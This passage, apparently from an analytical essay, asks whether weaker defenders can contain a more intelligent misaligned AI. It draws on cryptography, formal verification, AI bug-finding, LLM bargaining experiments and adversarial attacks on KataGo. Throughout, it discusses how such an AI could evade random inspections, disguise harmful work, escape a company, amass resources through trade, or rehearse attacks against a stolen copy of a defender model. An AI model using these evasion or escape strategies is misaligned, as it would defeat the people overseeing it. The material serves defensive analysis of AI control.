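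In 2007, players on the website Absolute Poker worked out that somebody was using an account that could see everyone's cards. Cepheus's strategy would not have protected them, because it was calculated on the assumption that each player's cards are private.

### Which game is the real one?

Real contests resemble ordinary matching pennies when the players can't add moves. Bowling and colleagues mention that security agencies have used game theory to plan airport checkpoints, air marshals' flights and coast guard patrols. An attacker who wants to board a plane must choose a flight, and however intelligent he is, he can't work out which flights have marshals if the authorities assign marshals at random and keep the list secret. Random inspections of factories, accounts or an AI's work have the same advantage, as long as the inspector can recognise wrongdoing. An attacker who can make harmful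 work look harmless gains an advantage over the inspector.

Wars, epidemics and struggles for political power are rich domains, so they are much more like the game with the extra move. Choosing at random which expected approach to guard wouldn't have saved Fort Eben-Emael from the gliders.

An AI's attempt to take over the world would be more like a war, but the AI might have to win smaller contests that are closer to matching pennies, such as getting a shipment past random inspections. The less intelligent side could compete well in those contests if the AI couldn't avoid them.

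## Software and cryptography: defences that do not depend on outthinking the attacker

In computer security, weaker defenders have faced more able attackers for decades. A hospital with a handful of technicians, for example, may have to protect its records from a foreign intelligence service that employs hundreds of specialists. Such defenders rarely try to outthink their attackers, and rely instead on encryption and software that are supposed to work no matter who attacks.

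Some of these defences come with a mathematical proof that no attacker can succeed under stated conditions. Others rest on the unproven belief that breaking them would take far too much computing. Most ordinary software has neither kind of support, and its users rely on nobody finding its flaws.

### A cipher that intelligence can't break

To use a one-time pad, the sender and receiver first share a secret key, which is a list of random numbers from 0 to 25, one for each letter of the message. The sender moves each letter forward in the alphabet by the next number on the list, and the receiver moves it back. They never use those numbers again.

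Suppose a spy intercepts six letters. There are 26⁶ possible keys, about 309 million, and all are equally likely. Exactly one of them turns the intercepted letters into ATTACK, exactly one turns them into DEFEND, and the same is true of every other string of six letters. So for any message m and any intercepted text c,

P(m | c) = P(m)

Seeing the encrypted text does not change the spy's best guess about the message. The American mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof of this in 1949. A superintelligence that tried every key would produce every possible six-letter message, with no way to tell which one was real.

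The protection comes from randomness, as it does for someone who flips a coin in matching pennies. It disappears if the key isn't random, doesn't stay secret or gets used twice. In early 1942 the Soviet Union printed thousands of pages of key in duplicate, and American codebreakers eventually read at least parts of about 3,000 Soviet messages.

The one-time pad is also impractical for most purposes, because both sides must already share a secret key at least as long as all the messages they will send. A shopper and an online shop can't meet beforehand to exchange one. Everyday encryption uses short keys instead, and its security depends on unproved assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard to solve.

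### Proofs about programs

In formal verification, someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what a program must or must not do, and then proves that the program meets it for every input the specification covers. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof.

Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI makes things up while writing such a proof, because the checker will reject any invalid step. A defender could therefore get its proofs from a more intelligent AI, even one it doesn't trust. The defender would still need to read the specification carefully, because a hostile AI might correctly prove something slightly different from what the defender wanted.

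Until recently, hardly anyone could afford formal verification. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the cost of verifying seL4 at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Completed in 2009, seL4 was the first general-purpose operating system kernel with such a proof. (The kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program can do.)

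In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Accounts of the proofs' length range from 180 million lines, in Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, to a billion, in Keles (2026), *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. That is too much for anyone to read, but no one has to, because a proof checker verified the proofs.

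The libraries come from a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Claude proved that 239 of the project's test programs will exit normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or failing a built-in check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

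The proofs have several limits:

- They describe a mathematical model of a computer that has a RISC-V processor, runs Linux, and gives the program a fixed amount of memory.
- They assume that the program runs as a single thread, doing one thing at a time.
- They cover the parts of each library that the test programs use, and don't rule out bugs elsewhere.
- They don't show that a library gives the right answers, except where a test checks for them.

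Claude also couldn't complete a proof for some of the test programs. But the proofs it did complete are important because Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each attributed about 70 percent of their serious security flaws to memory errors. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs along the way that had gone undetected for years.

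Within these limits, the attacker's intelligence makes no difference. If no input under 64 megabytes makes the program misuse memory, a superintelligence can't find one.

Most desktop computers and servers have x86 processors rather than RISC-V ones. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) notes that x86 is harder to model, but describes a machine-checked proof covering everything one x86 program does under Linux. Eleven days later, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google, 2026) reported that AI agents had gone beyond the absence of crashes and proved the main security guarantees of the messaging app Signal for the actual machine code of its encryption library. One of these guarantees is that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read yesterday's messages.

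Proofs can also make up for a lack of ability in whoever is looking for bugs. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes bugs in blockchain software that surfaced during verification after a leading AI model had missed them. The company was checking its own product, so this is only modest evidence, but the result makes sense because a proof has to cover every case, including those a reader might skip because they look harmless.

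### Two beliefs that turned out to be false

Signal's guarantees still depend on certain mathematical problems being hard, which nobody has proved. Cryptographers believe they are hard because many capable people have tried and failed to solve them quickly. In October 2026, AI showed that such a record can be unreliable when it overturned two well-known beliefs of this kind, though everyday encryption relies on neither.

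The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, so a list ten times as long takes a hundred times as long. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the standard methods take about n³ steps. Decades of work had sped up the solutions only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n, so many researchers assumed that nobody could lower the exponents 2 and 3.

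*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions. It lowered the exponent in the running time from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified, strengthened and extended it. Claude then verified the main results with the proof checker Lean.

The new algorithm builds on a 1981 algebraic identity and a 1982 method for multiplying matrices. Experts had known about both for more than forty years, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. Their failures, and everyone else's, were much better evidence of how hard the problem was for people than of how hard it would be for a different kind of mind.

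But experts who saw Claude's discovery could understand it and build on it within weeks, unlike the tenth-century observer looking at an air conditioner. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different algorithm for 3SUM that needs only tricks with subtraction, not matrix multiplication, and takes about five pages to explain. A defender whose encryption had just failed might not have weeks to respond.

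### Almost nothing changed in practice

For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 divides the number of steps by

1,000,000^0.0008 ≈ 1.011

which is a saving of about 1.1 percent. For shortest paths between a million points, it is about 0.7 percent. To halve the work of 3SUM, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, and there are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. These figures also ignore the extra work that the new algorithm does at each stage, which would probably wipe out the saving on any real computer.

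Encryption has enough margin to withstand a loss like this. Guessing a 128-bit key takes up to 2¹²⁸ attempts. If an attacker found a method that lowered the exponent in the same proportion as for 3SUM, the maximum would fall 3.5 percent, to about 2^127.95. The defender could more than cancel that by making the key one bit longer, which would double the attacker's work.

So a trusted bound can be wrong by too little to matter in practice, but the next discovery may be larger. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, an encryption scheme that had reached the fourth round of a US government competition to find encryption that resists quantum computers. Its security rested on a problem that specialists had studied for about ten years. The break took about an hour on one processor core, and a longer key would not have prevented it.

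Small improvements can also add up. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent for multiplying matrices from 3 to about 2.81, and it is now below 2.372. These improvements took people more than half a century, and AI might make a similar series much faster.

Many beliefs about which problems are hard can also fail at once. Researchers had shown that a fast algorithm for 3SUM or shortest paths would give fast algorithms for many other problems, and had treated this as evidence that those problems were hard too. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) notes that these links are still correct but are no longer evidence of hardness. It then shows that many of the geometric results hold under a different assumption. Of the three central assumptions in this area, only the one about logical formulas still stands.

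A defender can prepare for this without knowing which belief will fail. Signal combines older encryption with a newer kind designed to resist quantum computers, and an attacker has to break both. If each had a 10 percent chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1 percent. The real chance is probably higher, because an attacker intelligent enough to break one is more likely to break the other.

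### Hoping that nobody finds the flaw

Most software has no proof of security, and nobody has good reason to think its flaws are hard to find. It has been fairly safe because few people had the skill and patience to look. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws that the company initially gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic said some of the flaws the model found had survived decades of human review and millions of automated tests. One of them had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

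Finding a flaw is a different skill from exploiting it (turning it into a working attack). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement, especially in simulated multi-step attacks.

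Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations reported 142 percent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and much of the increase may have come from more searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

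A defender can manage with less skill than an attacker needs, because someone who finds and repairs a flaw doesn't have to know how to exploit it. If a weaker model is nearly as good as a stronger one at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them, it may still be good enough for defence.

### Can smaller models find the same flaws?

Fort tested this directly in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. His company, AISLE, sells an AI system that finds and repairs flaws, so he had an interest in showing that the choice of model matters less than the system around it. He took flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos could do, isolated the relevant code, and gave it to small, cheap models.

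All eight models, including one that was tiny by current standards, found a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. An old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was harder. One small model explained it completely, several identified part of it, and another marked the code as sound. Rankings changed so much from task to task that no model was best overall.

Readers of *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that Fort had done the hardest part for the models by choosing which code to show them. He acknowledges that the models would do no better if they had to search a whole program. Prompted by a reader's question, he also gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and they still reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 trials.

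False alarms are a serious problem in a large search. If ten of a program's 10,000 pieces of code contain a flaw, a model that spots all ten but also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the sound pieces will produce about 110 reports, and only one in eleven will be real. At the rate in Fort's trial, there would be more than 6,000 false alarms. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary code, because the repaired code in the trial looked very much like the flawed version. Someone still has to check the reports, and for much open-source software that work falls to volunteers.

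Mythos did much better on this. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws that it and other Claude models had found by 2 November and confirmed 94 percent of them, according to a public count by Anthropic (2026). Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. *Large Language Monkeys* measured this gap between producing a good answer and recognising one in 2024.

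Better tools can close some of that gap. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* reports that the security engineer Niels Provos used models anyone could buy, running inside a program that gave them tools and a memory, to reproduce findings of the kind Mythos had made. AISLE's system had been finding flaws in widely used software since mid-2025, well before Mythos, including all 12 of those fixed in one security release of the encryption library OpenSSL.

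### Source code, early warning and computing time

More computing time helps a weaker defender if its model has a reasonable chance of finding each flaw and the number of flaws is limited. The best evidence for this comes from curl, a data-transfer program that experts have examined about as thoroughly as any. Its maintainers had reportedly already searched it for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

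This resembles a contest in which a less intelligent defender searches for flaws first and a more intelligent attacker searches afterwards. Mythos, in the attacker's role, found almost nothing. But this is only one program, Mythos was only months ahead of the older tools, and most software has been examined far less.

Defenders of private software can read its source code, while an attacker may have only the finished program to study. Open-source software removes this advantage because both sides can read the code. The defender's more lasting advantage is that it can change the code. It can remove unused features, rewrite parts that are hard to verify, or replace the program with a simpler one, and the attacker has to work with what remains.

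Early warning has helped less than it should have. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations had access to Mythos before the public. By late May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

Open-source projects couldn't keep up. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to their maintainers and knew of repairs for only 629, about one in eight. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs, but several maintainers had asked it in the spring to slow down. By November, nearly seven months had passed since Mythos was announced, and Epoch AI had judged the model to be about that far ahead of the trend.

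Companies that could repair their own code did better, using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model already on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Having the staff and authority to make repairs mattered more here than which model had found the flaws.

In Project Glasswing, the company with the best model gave it to defenders first, so for a while the defenders were the more capable side. The project therefore also doesn't test what happens when the defender is less intelligent. A misaligned AI that was ahead of everyone else would have no reason to give its opponents that head start.

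### What the proofs leave out

Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker use a forged certificate to set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. A program can accept a forged certificate without crashing, so a proof that it never crashes wouldn't have ruled out this flaw. Somebody would have had to put "never accept a forged certificate" into the specification and state exactly what that means.

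*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that specifications have become the bottleneck now that AI makes proofs easy to produce. This restores part of the more intelligent side's advantage, because the defender has to think of everything that matters and an attacker can exploit any omission it notices. But the task is much smaller than before. The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, or roughly 500 printed pages, which a team of experts can read.

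A verified program also relies on other things that may have no proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports on a test that ran such a program 105 million times. The test found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered.

Most proofs don't cover the processor either. In 2018 researchers revealed that flaws in most modern processors could let one program read another's secrets, even if neither program had a bug. A proof's model of the processor describes what the manufacturer intended, and a more intelligent attacker may know more about what the chip really does.

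People's behaviour is even harder to put into a specification. At one bank in Project Glasswing, someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to arrange a $1.5 million transfer. Mythos helped the bank stop the transfer, but the fraud depended on deceiving people and would have worked just as well against a bank with perfect software.

Verified software also has to replace existing software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the safer ones to start with, while the Linux kernel has around 40 million. A repair also protects only those who install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry program used that flaw to spread to more than 200,000 computers, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. Installing the update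 didn't require much intelligence, but many hospitals had old equipment and few people to maintain it. An AI far less capable than the attacker could do much of this work, if the hospitals trusted it to change machines that patients depend on.

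## Contests between stronger and weaker AI systems

Most of the contests described so far involved people, but researchers have also set AIs of unequal ability against each other, mostly in bargaining and the board game Go. In bargaining, the stronger model has usually got somewhat better terms. But in Go, a program that loses to amateurs has almost always beaten another program that is among the strongest players in the world.

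### An office market run by AI agents

In December 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. Each person then got an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting the employees.

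Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes four versions of this market that ran at the same time. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. People didn't know about the difference. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

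Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, it could estimate how much the model itself mattered:

- People with Opus closed about 2.07 more deals than people with Haiku.
- Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average.
- When Opus was the buyer, it paid $2.45 less.

The mean price was $20.05, so a Haiku buyer would have needed roughly 12 percent more money to buy the same things. A fairly small advantage in resources would therefore have made up for the difference in ability. The 12 percent figure may be a little too high, since Opus agents may have been better at spotting good opportunities, which would make them look like better hagglers than they were. Some individual gaps were much larger. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

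Owners couldn't make up the difference by telling their agents to bargain hard. Those instructions had no detectable effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the owners who gave them.

The people with the weaker model also didn't notice. Fairness ratings, where 4 meant fair to both sides, averaged 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be due to chance.

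The weaker side may not notice that it is losing, which is more worrying than the prices it gets. North Vietnam's commanders knew which battles they had lost and changed their tactics. A side that loses a little in each of many deals that look fair sees no reason to change. A misaligned AI that could gather money and computers through ordinary trade might never have to fight for them.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, and one asked his agent not to haggle because he wanted to seem nice. The gap might be wider between strangers trying to exploit each other.

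### Bigger models and better deals

An earlier simulation found a similar pattern. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses, each as both buyer and seller. They gave both sides the retail price, but gave only the seller the wholesale cost. They also tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model, the largest about 64 times the size of the smallest. Larger versions got better deals in both roles.

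To measure the gap in money, the researchers compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. The baseline was DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, bargaining with a copy of itself. Against DeepSeek-R1, weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more than the baseline, and weaker sellers received 7 to 14 percent less.

One likely reason for the difference is that the list price limited how much buyers could overpay. When DeepSeek-R1 played itself, the discount was only about 6 percent, so a buyer who got no discount would have paid only about 6.5 percent more. A weak seller could be bargained down all the way to the wholesale cost, so the same gap in ability did more damage to sellers.

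Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AIs over supply contracts. In one part of the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bargained with the smaller GPT-5-mini. These are the buyer's average shares of the total profit:

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini sells | 52.3% | 41.9% |

The stronger model did better in either role. As a seller it also held out longer before agreeing, by about 0.43 rounds on average.

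Between models from different companies, though, general ability was a poor guide to how much profit each would keep. Qwen3-Max was Alibaba's most capable model in Liang and Xu's study, but it kept only 27.3 percent of the profit when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 47.9 percent in the same role. Liang and Xu don't know what causes these differences, which could come from the training data or the way each company rewards its models. When two AIs are close in overall ability, the weaker one may still be better at a particular contest.

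### Varying resources and ability separately

The formula in the opening section gave resources and intelligence separate weights, and the weight on intelligence couldn't be estimated from human wars. An experiment that varied both resources and intelligence would be much more useful. Liang and Xu came close, because they also varied how well each side could tolerate delay.

They did this with a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A profit of π agreed in round t is worth

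δ^(t − 1) × π

to that side. If δ is 0.9, a profit agreed in the third round keeps 81 percent of its value. If δ is 0.4, it keeps only 16 percent. A high δ is like a large reserve of cash or food, since it lets a side refuse a bad offer and wait for a better one. The prompts told both AIs both numbers.

Each pairing of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini bargained under four combinations of discount factors, 240 times in all. A side with a higher discount factor loses less by waiting. Buyers got about 67 percent of the profit when their discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and about 26 percent when these were reversed. Reversing the discount factors therefore changed the buyers' share by about 40 percentage points, while changing which model was on which side changed it by about 17.

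If the two effects add, GPT-5-mini buying from GPT-5.2 would get about 60 percent of the profit when it was the side that could wait. The less able AI would get the larger share because it had the better position. This is the most direct support in these experiments for the hope that resources can make up for lower ability.

But the size of each effect depends on the size of the gap that produced it. A difference between 0.9 and 0.4 is very large in this game, while GPT-5-mini is a smaller model of the same generation as GPT-5.2. A wider gap in ability might have moved the split by more than 17 points. The result also favors whichever side can wait, which could be the misaligned AI.

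Zhu and colleagues instead gave their buyers five different budgets, from 80 percent of the wholesale cost to 120 percent of the retail price. Bigger budgets led to smaller discounts, and the highest and lowest average discounts were almost 9 percentage points apart. Part of this difference is mechanical, because a buyer with little money can only buy at a large discount.

With the largest budget, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen models sometimes paid more than the listed retail price. Typically the seller asked how much the buyer could spend, the buyer told it, and the seller raised its price to match. The prompt had told buyers not to reveal their budgets unless necessary. The stronger models in the study never overpaid in this way. A weaker buyer's extra money therefore partly benefited its opponent, much as a defender's computers would benefit an attacker who took them over, though on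 a small scale.

Liang and Xu also varied how much GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering. More reasoning led to faster agreements but didn't change how the two sides split the profit. Both sides seem to have been copies of GPT-5.2 with the same reasoning setting. If so, the result doesn't show what happens when only one side can reason for longer. None of these bargaining experiments varied the number of AIs on each side, and Barak's argument that many weaker AIs can contain one stronger AI depends heavily on that number.

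### Advantages that models failed to use

A side can hold a strong bargaining position and get nothing from it. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models bargain with copies of themselves over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. The prompts gave the seller either a strong position, with many interested buyers and no hurry, or a weak one, with a recession and an urgent need for cash. Buyers got similar advantages and disadvantages.

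With GPT-4.1-nano on both sides and details about the house in the prompt, the median price was $235,000 whether the seller was strong or weak. With GPT-4o-mini, it was $225,000 in both cases. Each model seemed to drift towards a particular price whatever its position.

The limits of $225,000 and $235,000 stayed the same throughout, so the advantage existed only in the description, and a model that used only the numbers would have missed it. In Liang and Xu's study, the advantage was a number in the profit formula, and the models responded to it less than the theory of bargaining between perfectly rational players predicts. Under that theory, the buyer's share should have been about 91 percent when the buyer had the advantage in waiting and 13 percent when the seller had it, a difference of 78 points. Across all nine models playing copies of themselves, the shares were about 71 and 40 percent,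 a difference of about 31 points, or two-fifths of the predicted difference.

Knowledge about an opponent is also a resource, and armies spend heavily on it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether such knowledge helped in negotiating ten terms of a car deal, such as price, colour and warranty. In some runs they gave one side a ranked list of what the other side cared about. A good negotiator would use the list to concede terms that the other side wants but it cares little about, and demand something valuable in return.

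When only the seller had the list, the seller did worse than when neither side had one, and the buyer did better. The model's written reasoning showed that it had identified the buyer's priorities correctly and early, but it then tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in exchange. Cosentino and colleagues next required the model to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. This made individual offers look more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

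These two studies used copies of the same model on both sides, so they don't measure a gap in ability. They do suggest that *a*, the weight on resources in the opening formula, varies with how well a side can use its resources, much as the value of better equipment at 73 Easting depended on skill. A defender AI with ten times the attacker's money and excellent intelligence reports might get much less than a tenfold advantage from them.

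People could make up for some of this by deciding in advance how the defender should use what it has. The results with the trade template and the leaked budgets suggest that an instruction in the prompt may not be enough. A hard limit in the payment software would be more reliable because it works even when the model stops following its instructions.

### A poor Go player that beats a superhuman one

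The contests in Go had the opposite result. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board and capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo is the strongest Go program anyone can download, and is far better than any human in ordinary play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

This attacker began untrained in Go and practised against frozen copies of KataGo, first weak versions from KataGo's training history, then stronger ones as it started winning. It could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but couldn't look inside the network.

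The first attacker exploited a loophole in the scoring by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It trained with about 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 99.9 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. The researchers closed the loophole by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and then trained a new attacker.

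The new attacker found a deeper problem, which is that KataGo is bad at judging whether a ring of connected stones is in danger. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring, then surrounds and captures it. Like the employees with Haiku, KataGo has no sign that it is losing. For most of the game it typically puts its chance of winning above 99 percent, and often that estimate collapses only one move before the capture.

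Before each move, KataGo examines possible future positions, and researchers can change how many it examines without changing the program. The attacker examined 600 positions per move.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it examines 4,096 positions per move. At 10 million, it needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, and it examined over 16,000 times as many positions as its opponent. It still lost most of the games, though the last two rows are based on only 50 games each.

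These figures allow a rough calculation of the exchange rate. KataGo's odds of winning rose from 0.027/0.973 to 0.28/0.72 as its search grew by a factor of about 2,440. In the opening formula this gives

a ≈ (−0.94 + 3.58) / ln(2,440) ≈ 0.34

If the trend continued, KataGo would need to examine about 160 million positions per move to win half its games, which would take most of a day for each move. More search did help, but it took a great deal of computation because the extra search relied on the same faulty evaluation of positions.

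The attacker was also trained with about 14 percent as much computing power as its victim. It plays badly enough to lose to amateurs, and Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that his team had beaten such attackers fairly easily.

KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Rating each player's ability with a single number cannot reproduce this circle. If C in the opening formula is a ratio of two such numbers, then KataGo must be better than anyone who loses to an amateur, including the attacker. The formula can summarize ordinary play reasonably well and still be completely wrong about an opponent trained to exploit one weakness.

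People can learn the ring attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and used the attack without a computer's help. *Human games* records that he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

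In December 2022 KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to a small share of its training games. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47 percent of games at 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair further and tried two others. In one, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. In the other, they built a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case the original kind was to blame. They trained fresh attackers against each, and the attackers won this often when their victims examined 65,536 positions per move:

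| Defended program | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Program with a different kind of network | 78% |

The first figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. The version of KataGo in the second figure had more training on ring positions, but the figure is still higher, probably because the researchers had trained a better attacker.

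Every attack in the table used some form of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then prevent it from taking a stone back. That attacker won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did much worse when it searched more.

The defences had some effect. After the nine rounds, KataGo almost always beat the attackers it had already met. One newly trained attacker won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096, so extra search was far more useful once training had corrected part of the weakness. Finding new attacks in the nine rounds took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, but new variations kept turning up, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the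 balance favours the attacker.

Someone who understands the ring attack can explain it to a human beginner in a few minutes, and the beginner will then recognise variations that KataGo still misjudges after a great deal of training. This suggests that a less intelligent mind can be useful if it has different blind spots. An amateur who already knew about rings could watch KataGo's games and warn it about them, saving it from losses it fails to predict.

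The newest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. According to KataGo's training site, the program has since moved to a larger type of network, and its training continued into 2025. Tseng and colleagues' tests appear to be the most recent systematic ones, so it isn't clear how vulnerable KataGo is now.

### Practising against a copy

The Go results are the best evidence that a much better player can lose to a much worse one. They give some hope to a less intelligent defender, because a superintelligence might also have weaknesses that a simple opponent could exploit. Nobody designed KataGo to misjudge rings, and professionals had used it for years without discovering this kind of attack.

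But the attacker needed many games to find the weakness. Wang and colleagues gave it a copy of its opponent, which stayed the same while the attacker tried different approaches. Much of the intelligence in the contest was therefore in the training process and the people who designed it, rather than in the weak player that resulted.

Whether this helps a defender depends on which side has a copy of the other. If a misaligned AI escapes from a company, the company probably still has the original and could search it for weaknesses at leisure. The escaped AI may have changed since, but some weaknesses survive even large changes. The ring attacker won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, without having practised against it, and Pelrine beat Leela Zero too.

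The attacker can use the same method if the defender AI is a public model, or one whose files the attacker has stolen, by practising in private until it finds something that works. A more intelligent attacker would presumably need fewer attempts, and it could choose when to use what it had found. Defenders could make this harder by keeping their models secret and changing them often, so that the attacker is always practising against an old version. They could also combine AIs trained in very different ways, though the program with a different kind of network had the same weakness as KataGo.

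### How bargaining and Go differ from war

Unlike a country facing invasion, an AI in these bargaining experiments could refuse a bad offer. In most of the experiments, an AI that refused ended up with nothing, which limited its losses much as a minimax strategy does.

Even this protection requires some ability. Liang and Xu told every AI to reject contracts that would lose it money. The best model from each company never made such a deal with a copy of itself, and the three models made only three in 1,440 negotiations with one another. GPT-4o-mini agreed to a loss-making contract in 36.2 percent of its negotiations, usually because it had overestimated what it would earn as a buyer. A few lines of code that calculated the profit would have stopped most of these deals, so the weaker model could have avoided them without being more intelligent.

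The stakes were also small and the players could try again. Losing $2.45 on a purchase doesn't make the next purchase harder, whereas an army that loses a battle has fewer soldiers for the next one. After each successful attack on KataGo, its developer still had the program and could train it against the attack. A society that lost control of its power stations or its laboratories might not get a second chance.

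The rules were also fixed. Agents in Project Deal couldn't steal the folding bike or break into another agent's account, and the Go attacker could only place stones or pass. In a rich domain, a more intelligent side could look for moves outside the rules, but these experiments didn't allow that. They measure how much ability helps when both sides already know every type of move, which is probably where it helps least.

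Finally, most of the gaps were modest. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 came from the same company at about the same time and were trained on similar text. Haiku could understand anything Opus wrote and could have come up with most of its tactics. The widest gap in ordinary skill was between KataGo and its attacker. KataGo was the better player and still lost, but only to an opponent that had unlimited time to study it.
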